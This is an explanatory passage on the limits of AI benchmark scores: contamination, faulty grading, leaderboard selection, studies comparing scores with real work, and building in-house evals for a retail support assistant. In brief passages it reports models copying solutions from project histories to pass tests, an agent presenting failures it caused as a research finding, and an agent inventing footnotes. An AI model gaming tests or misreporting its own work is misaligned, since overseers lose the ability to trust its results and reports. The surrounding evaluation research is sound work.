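Phi-4-Reasoning's 30.3% depends heavily on the program that extracted its answers. The model writes out long reasoning, from which the program evidently often picked up a letter that was not the final answer. When Manik and Wang searched the full replies with a more lenient program, 84.9% were correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the strict program found no answer in 96% of the zero-shot replies, and the score was 4.2% with that program and 45.4% with the lenient one. Those replies averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly what the 512-token limit allows, so the limit probably cut many of them off before the model reached its answer.

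Manik and Wang treat the strict score as the result and use the lenient one only to explain failures. A team whose software parses replies the same way would see the same failures, so the strict score is informative for that team. If the team can change the parser and the length limit in an afternoon, the lenient score is a better guide to the results it would get.

The choice of prompt can also change how models rank. The following scores are for three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the few-shot version adds worked examples.

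| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B (smallest) | 50.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (largest) | 60.2% | 41.8% | 69.8% |

The smallest model beats the largest by 9 points with the chain-of-thought prompt but loses by 10 and 17 points with the other two prompts. One possible reason is that the chain-of-thought prompt required reasoning but allowed only a bare answer. On ARC-Challenge, Manik and Wang tried a prompt that allowed a few short steps before a final answer line, and the average accuracy of four models rose from 57.9% to 89.3%.

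The combined ranking over all four benchmarks was steadier. Switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompts reversed the order of only two of the 21 pairs of models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B led with 77.6%, ahead of Gemma-4-E4B with 75.8%, and kept the lead in 926 of 1,000 random redraws of the questions. But the gap was not statistically significant, and weighting the four benchmarks equally put the smaller model slightly ahead.

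### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web. If a model has trained on the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, its score partly reflects memory.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In a separate case, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that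 the bug report did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling in its reasoning roughly which release had introduced it.

The audit proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. To look for an effect on scores, Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a large set of academic multiple-choice questions, so that each described its subject indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since an indirect question may be harder.

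A model can also score higher because it has practised on similar questions, even if it has never seen the test itself. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a language model built for mathematics with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on reasoning problems. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the published results. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same kind of practice on the benchmark. They trained each model on one question with its answer, then on the remaining questions without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The gap nearly vanished, although a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. The 27-point advantage is real for a team that uses the models without further training,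 but it may not carry over to tasks unlike those in the fine-tuning.

### Faulty items, faulty graders and saturation

Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was option A for all 500 questions in their first version of TruthfulQA. Phi-4-Reasoning had scored 100% on the 238 questions in the main comparison. After the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 0.6% on the full 500 with the same type of prompt. Answering A every time would have scored 23.8% on the shuffled questions.

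Faults in coding benchmarks are harder to spot. OpenAI took the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the task description, so a working solution that names the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

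If 59.4% of 138 tasks, or 82 of the benchmark's 500, are close to unsolvable, a model without inside knowledge can score at most about 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The 2.7-point gap between the best score and this limit is smaller than the 3.4-point margin of error for a score on 500 tasks. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning the leading models score so close to the limit that chance, memorization and faulty tasks account for much of the difference between them.

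OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too. Software agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 34.1% as broken.

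Even on the lower estimate of how many tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed a good number of broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score, and passing even a sound test doesn't show that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

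### Tasks that do not represent the ability

A benchmark can have perfect items and still not measure the ability in its title. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to narrow them further to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. Two experts coded each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),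 so the study's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. In 12.3%, all the items came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Exact matching against an answer key was by far the most common grading method, used in 81.3%. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks and companies' internal ones may be better or worse.

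### Questions that come in groups

To correct the margin of error for related questions, Miller adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group to the square of the ordinary standard error. Let $d_i$ be the score on question $i$ minus the average score over all $n$ questions. Counting each pair once,

$$SE_{\text{grouped}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j) \text{ in the same group}} d_i\, d_j$$

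If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

MGSM, for example, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. In Miller's data, the standard error on these 2,500 questions rises from 0.86 to 1.62 points when translations of the same problem are treated as related, which widens the 95% margin from 1.7 to 3.2 points. The 2,500 questions are about as informative as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the standard error grows by only 10%.

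Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty in a score when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. AIME has 30 questions in each year's set. If a model answers all 30 correctly, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Manik and Wang use, runs from 89% to 100%.

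### What different benchmarks have in common

Since every benchmark has its own faults, researchers have tried to extract what many of them share. Psychologists do this for human test results with latent-factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities. With a single factor, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b f_m + \varepsilon_{mb}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's average score, $f_m$ is the model's level of the hidden ability, and $\lambda_b$, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark responds to that ability. The last term covers everything else, including specialised skills, contamination and luck. Suppose benchmark X has an average of 60 and a loading of 10, and benchmark Y has an average of 70 and a loading of 5. A model that scores 80 on X has an ability level of 2, so its predicted score on Y is also 80. Loadings also provide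 evidence about validity, because a "reasoning" benchmark that barely responds to the factor behind other reasoning benchmarks probably measures something else.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos review an earlier study in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) objects that such a factor may be little more than model size, because size predicts performance so well that a statistical method for identifying a common ability is likely to pick up size instead. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, this model did not need the dominant factor, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling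 laws, which relate performance to size.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used shared factors to fill in missing scores. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23.3% of the possible combinations. In the complete parts of this table, two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models. When they hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. Predicting a model's other scores from five benchmarks gave a median error of 3.9 points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points when the predictions were based only on older data.

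Scores on different public benchmarks evidently correlate strongly, so a long list of high scores is less impressive than it looks. The release of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, included results on 43 benchmarks, which provide far fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence.

Predictable scores are not necessarily valid, though, because model size, or training aimed at benchmarks in general, could also make scores rise together. The predictions are too imprecise to separate models with similar scores, since half of them miss by more than 4.6 points. The method also needs a benchmark on which other models already have scores (at least eight in this study). No model has a published score for handling refund disputes with the retailer's help pages and order records, so the method can't predict success in that product.

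### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena, the best-known vote-based leaderboard, has no answer key. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, with ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the estimated chance that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_a-R_b)/400}}$$

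A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the model 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means only 53%.

Because the prompts are new, memorised answers are less of a problem than with a fixed test. But a vote records which reply a visitor liked, and a visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not notice an error. The overall rating also averages over very different users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that rankings for separate combinations of language and task contain many more lopsided match-ups, where one model nearly always wins, than rankings from votes split at random or by hour. The global ranking could therefore mislead a retailer with Portuguese-speaking customers.

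The most serious criticism is that developers report results selectively. As Kearns recounts, Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 that this had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Developers could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average score about two standard errors above its true level.

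LMArena, which ran the site, disputed some of the paper's figures. It also replied that any developer could submit variants, and that it was not unfair if one chose to test more than others. This is a better response to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical objection. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but not the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like best, which is a real advantage if the aim is to please voters.

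Developers can do the same with conventional benchmarks, because they can choose which scores to announce and which prompt to use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection contained scores for only 7.6% of the possible combinations of models and benchmarks before they removed models and benchmarks with few scores.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Benchmarks have been useful despite these distortions. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings are the most reliable result they produce, and that the scores are much less reliable.

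His evidence comes from image recognition. A model's accuracy on one set of images does not carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models mostly does. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. A harder or noisier test lowers every model's score, and the ranking stays the same as long as the scores fall about equally.

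Hardt says that this stability does not extend to language models. In the image studies, every model trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own, and some models are better prepared for a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.52 between the rankings, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Even between two mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.55. After they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. All 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest systems.

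Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the organisers tune all models before the test, then under mild conditions the contest has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

When benchmarks are combined by average rank, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weaker models are added, which rank below both A and B on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed.

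### Drawing up a shortlist

Published scores can still eliminate most of the candidate models for the retailer's support assistant. The team could pick a few benchmarks that test skills close to its work, such as following instructions and using tools, and take the results from one organisation that tested every model with the same settings. A model that trails by 20 points on several of these benchmarks is unlikely to be the best choice. Models within a few points of each other should count as tied, and the team can choose between them on cost. In Manik and Wang's study, Gemma-4-E4B scored 1.8 points less than the leader but needed 15 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 48.

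That leaves perhaps four or five models to try in the assistant. The scores give the buyer limited evidence that one model is better than another at tasks like those in the benchmark. They are weaker evidence for comparing two vendors' finished assistants, which also differ in their documents, tools and safeguards. If a vendor announces that its new version scores three points higher, the engineer has a reason to rerun her own tests, but not to assume that the assistant has improved. The manager cannot base a release on these scores, because none of them measures replies from the retailer's system.

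## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

A shortlist based on benchmark scores is useful only if models with higher scores also do better work. Researchers have checked this by asking human experts to judge work that a benchmark had already graded, and by measuring what people achieve when they use the models. Most of the evidence comes from software development.

### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

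SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the model's change to the code passes the hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the software. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of how often maintainers would merge the models' changes.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or requested revisions, and gave a reason.

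METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as a rejection. When the maintainers looked at some of these failures, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid fix for only one task. (OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongful failures are more common among the hardest tasks.)

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the hidden tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after adjustment.

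The standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because METR's calculation treats the 68% as exact. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious problems, where the change broke other code or did not fix the reported bug even though it had passed the tests. The maintainers' taste therefore explains only part of the gap. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did under automated grading.

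The two ways of grading can also rank the models differently. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success:

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
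| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second of the five models when the tests judge its code, but is level with the oldest model when the maintainers do. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, and METR considers only the large overall drop robust. But GPT-5's lower rank under the maintainers' decisions is consistent with the reviews, in which its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

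The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR draws cautious conclusions from the study. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested is now more than a year old, and the maintainers reviewed the work without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. METR says that benchmarks are informative and that people can use them to compare models, but it objects to assuming that a model scoring 60% will resolve 60%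 of real issues.

### Developers with and without AI

A merge decision shows whether a change is good enough, but not whether the model saved anyone time. To measure that, METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

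This result surprised many people, because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, and trying AI first costs $c$ minutes of writing instructions, waiting and checking. With probability $p$ the result is usable, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is

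$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

which is less than $T$ only if $pT > c$. If AI succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it saves time as long as the attempt costs less than 30 minutes. If maintainers would accept only half of those successes, the limit falls to 15 minutes. An experienced developer who knows the code well can easily spend that long checking someone else's change.

The 2025 result is now out of date, and the follow-up trial did not produce a reliable replacement. The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither interval rules out no effect.

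METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. The resulting bias can be large. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four but doesn't affect the other six, AI cuts the total time by 20%. If the developer holds back those four, the trial shows no effect. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

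An outside reanalysis of the same data is consistent with this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to hold these tasks back from the experiment.

### Medical advice to members of the public

Professional developers can tell when a model's code is bad. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested what happens when people who are not experts use models for medical help. Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, led the study.

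The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

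When the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

In the conversations, people left out important symptoms, and the models suggested several possible conditions from which users often failed to pick the right one. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. Tests with simulated customers may also miss problems for the retailer, because a language model playing a customer will probably describe the problem more completely than a real customer does.

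All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have much more medical knowledge. But GPT-4o could already name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, so more knowledge alone would not have closed most of that gap. A newer model might help more if its questions to users were better.

Results also depend on the design of the system around the model. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared about 40,000 patient visits with and without a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. OpenAI had an interest in that result, and the study did not show that patients recovered better. Still, GPT-4o, whose benchmark scores would have been the same in both places, had not helped untrained people in Britain but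 evidently helped clinicians in Kenya, who knew what to write down and could judge the warnings.

### Benchmarks built from professional work

Some newer benchmarks test models on the kind of work that people are paid to do. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval, which cover 44 occupations, and other professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better.

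The essay also argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation, because AI's effects on the economy were still small. This is fairly weak evidence against the benchmark, since companies take time to adopt even a tool that works. A more direct reason to doubt the benchmark is that its tasks must be self-contained enough to give to many models and grade in the same way.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is stricter. It consists of freelance projects, and a model succeeds on one only if a client would accept the finished work. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

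GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval only about two months after the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The scores differ partly because the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture, which involve many files and can take days. The criteria also differ. A GDPval grader can prefer the model's report to the expert's even if both need corrections, whereas a client can reject a freelance project over one unusable file. Readers can therefore learn little about what a score means from the words "professional work" in a benchmark's name.

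Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks should not choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. That selection makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but an average over those fields is no more useful than GDPval's to a retailer choosing a support assistant.

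### Epoch's tests on its own jobs

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, gave AI agents three tasks from his own work, and they failed all three. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but the interface's predictions differed widely from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into a publishing tool but invented the footnotes.

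The institute repeated the exercise in October on a larger scale. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that every output would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean the models could take over 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low in an experiment it designed, and 22% of the runs returned no answer as a result. It then presented these failures as a finding about the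 models it was studying.

The two measures can differ widely. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.65, it meets all ten only $0.65^{10}$, or about 1.3%, of the time. At 0.95 per requirement, it meets all ten 60% of the time, and at 0.99, 90%. Real requirements are not independent, and some are harder than others, but a model can still improve for a long time before its work becomes acceptable, and then become useful quite quickly. This has already happened with a basic chart-making exercise, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step.

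*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but none of the six met the standard for employees. By contrast, OpenAI advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two statements use different standards, and a buyer can't tell from either whether the models meet the standard of the buyer's company.

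Tests like these are much less artificial than ordinary benchmarks. Human experts can notice faults that a fixed set of checks would miss, and the models have to find information and use tools themselves. But the models in the October test could not ask a colleague what a request meant, as an employee can. Eleven tasks at one research institute are also too few to predict how well a model will do in another company, or even to show which of two models with similar scores is better.

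### What causes the gaps

METR's maintainer study gives the clearest evidence about narrow graders because tests and maintainers both judged the same code. The tests checked only certain behaviour, while the maintainers considered everything that mattered to them. The retailer would see the same kind of gap if its software checked only whether a reply contained the correct refund period, but a support lead noticed that the reply answered the wrong question.

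Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks. In Epoch AI's October results, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgement. Models can struggle even with routine steps. Epoch AI noted in February that time horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures.

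Human interaction caused most of the gap in the Oxford study. The medical facts were the same whether the model got the complete scenario or a participant described it, but much of the information was lost before it reached either the model or the participant's final answer. Interaction is probably also the most important cause of such a gap for a support assistant, because all its information about a broken pair of headphones has to come from the customer or the order record.

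By contrast, a benchmark that allows only one attempt can make a model look less useful than it is, because a short comment from a person might be enough to fix its work. How much this matters depends on the work. A reviewer can probably get a naming problem in code fixed in a minute, but forty comments were not enough to fix the article at Epoch.

Because these causes vary by product and don't all affect results in the same direction, no standard adjustment can convert a benchmark score into a success rate in practice. Even among METR's three software projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

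### When better models give better results

Higher benchmark scores often go with better results in real work, even when the scores overstate performance. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, while benchmark scores also rose quickly. METR's original ten developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025 but probably worked faster with it later that year, though selection makes the size of the change uncertain.

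The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back the work where AI helps most. However, speeding up a script is a well-defined goal that a program can measure, so benchmark gains are most likely to carry over to this kind of work.

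The same limitation applies to an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Because the assessment measured progress largely by benchmarks, it is better evidence that AI helps raise scores than that higher scores lead to better products.

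Companies gain from AI coding tools, but less than results on single tasks suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

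If a change takes four hours to write and two to review, writing it twice as fast cuts the total from six hours to four. If review then takes three hours, the total is five, and half the saving is gone. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) likewise reports that developers with AI tools write much more code but don't release correspondingly more software.

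## Building a test set and checks for one application

The retailer has to build its own test to find out how well its assistant handles the company's refund policy, order records and customers. Suppose a first version has been answering a small share of customers for a month and has produced several thousand traces. A trace is the stored record of a conversation, including everything the assistant retrieved and every tool it called.

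### Reading traces and counting failures

The usual starting point is error analysis, in which someone reads traces, notes what went wrong, sorts the notes into groups and counts them. *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide on Hamel Husain's site, describes the procedure in detail and draws on a course that he and Shreya Shankar have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Its advice comes from experienced people who sell training in the method, not from an experiment.

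The engineer draws 80 traces at random and picks 20 more because something about them looks suspicious, such as a thumbs-down or an unusually long conversation. The suspicious ones will probably contain more failures, but only the random ones show how common a failure is. Customers also don't give a thumbs-down for errors they don't notice, such as a wrong refund period stated with confidence.

The support lead reads the traces because she knows the policy. She writes free-form notes instead of using a checklist, which would draw her attention to the problems already on it. In each trace, she notes the first thing that went wrong. If the lookup tool fetched the wrong order, that error probably also caused the wrong date and amount that follow. She also notes problems that the model did not cause, such as a missing tracking link that the system cannot fetch.

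*AI Evals* recommends that she read at least 30 traces before a language model suggests any failures, because its guesses could bias her judgement. After that, the model can search the remaining traces for similar cases, and she accepts or rejects each one. She stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure. Her notes on the 80 random traces might produce this list:

| Failure | Traces | Criterion for a pass | Check |
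|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number that the customer has already given | 11 | Does not ask again | None until the engineer has corrected the prompt |
| Gives the wrong delivery date | 9 | The date matches the order record | Code assertion |
| Sounds dismissive to an angry customer | 5 | Acknowledges the complaint before explaining the policy | Support lead or language-model judge |
| Says it has made a refund when it has not | 3 | The refund is in the database | Final state of the database |
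| Does not pass a safety complaint to a human agent | 1 | Passes it on | Comparison with a known answer |

The most common failure may not need a test. If the system prompt never told the assistant to look for an order number in the customer's message, the engineer can add that instruction and see whether the problem goes away. The rarest failure needs a test even if it seldom occurs, because the customer's complaint might be about a safety hazard such as an overheating battery.

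The counts give only rough estimates of failure rates. Three false refund messages in 80 traces are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a hundred has a 45% chance of not appearing in the 80 traces.

### From a failure to a test case

For each failure that persists, the team collects cases that could trigger it and decides what counts as a pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends criteria clear enough that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a case. If the support lead and a colleague disagree about whether a reply "acknowledges the complaint", they need to reword the criterion. Anthropic also recommends proving that each case is solvable by writing a solution that passes all its checks.

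The test set must include cases where the assistant should not take the action being tested. If every refund case in the test deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody scores 100%. When Anthropic tested web search in its own chat product, it needed questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

The two guides disagree about scoring. *AI Evals* recommends pass or fail, because people use the middle of a five-point scale to avoid deciding. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to make the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The retailer can do both by giving each step its own pass-or-fail check.

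Anthropic also advises teams to write tests before they build a feature. *AI Evals* generally advises against this because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but it makes an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning competitors. The retailer, for example, knows its refund limit before launch and can test it then, but it was unlikely to predict that the assistant would ask for order numbers twice.

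Once the team has 300 cases, it sets 100 aside. The engineer runs the other 200 every time she changes something, and the reserved 100 only when she has finished. New failures from later traces go into the 200, and some fresh cases go into the reserve.

### What each kind of check misses

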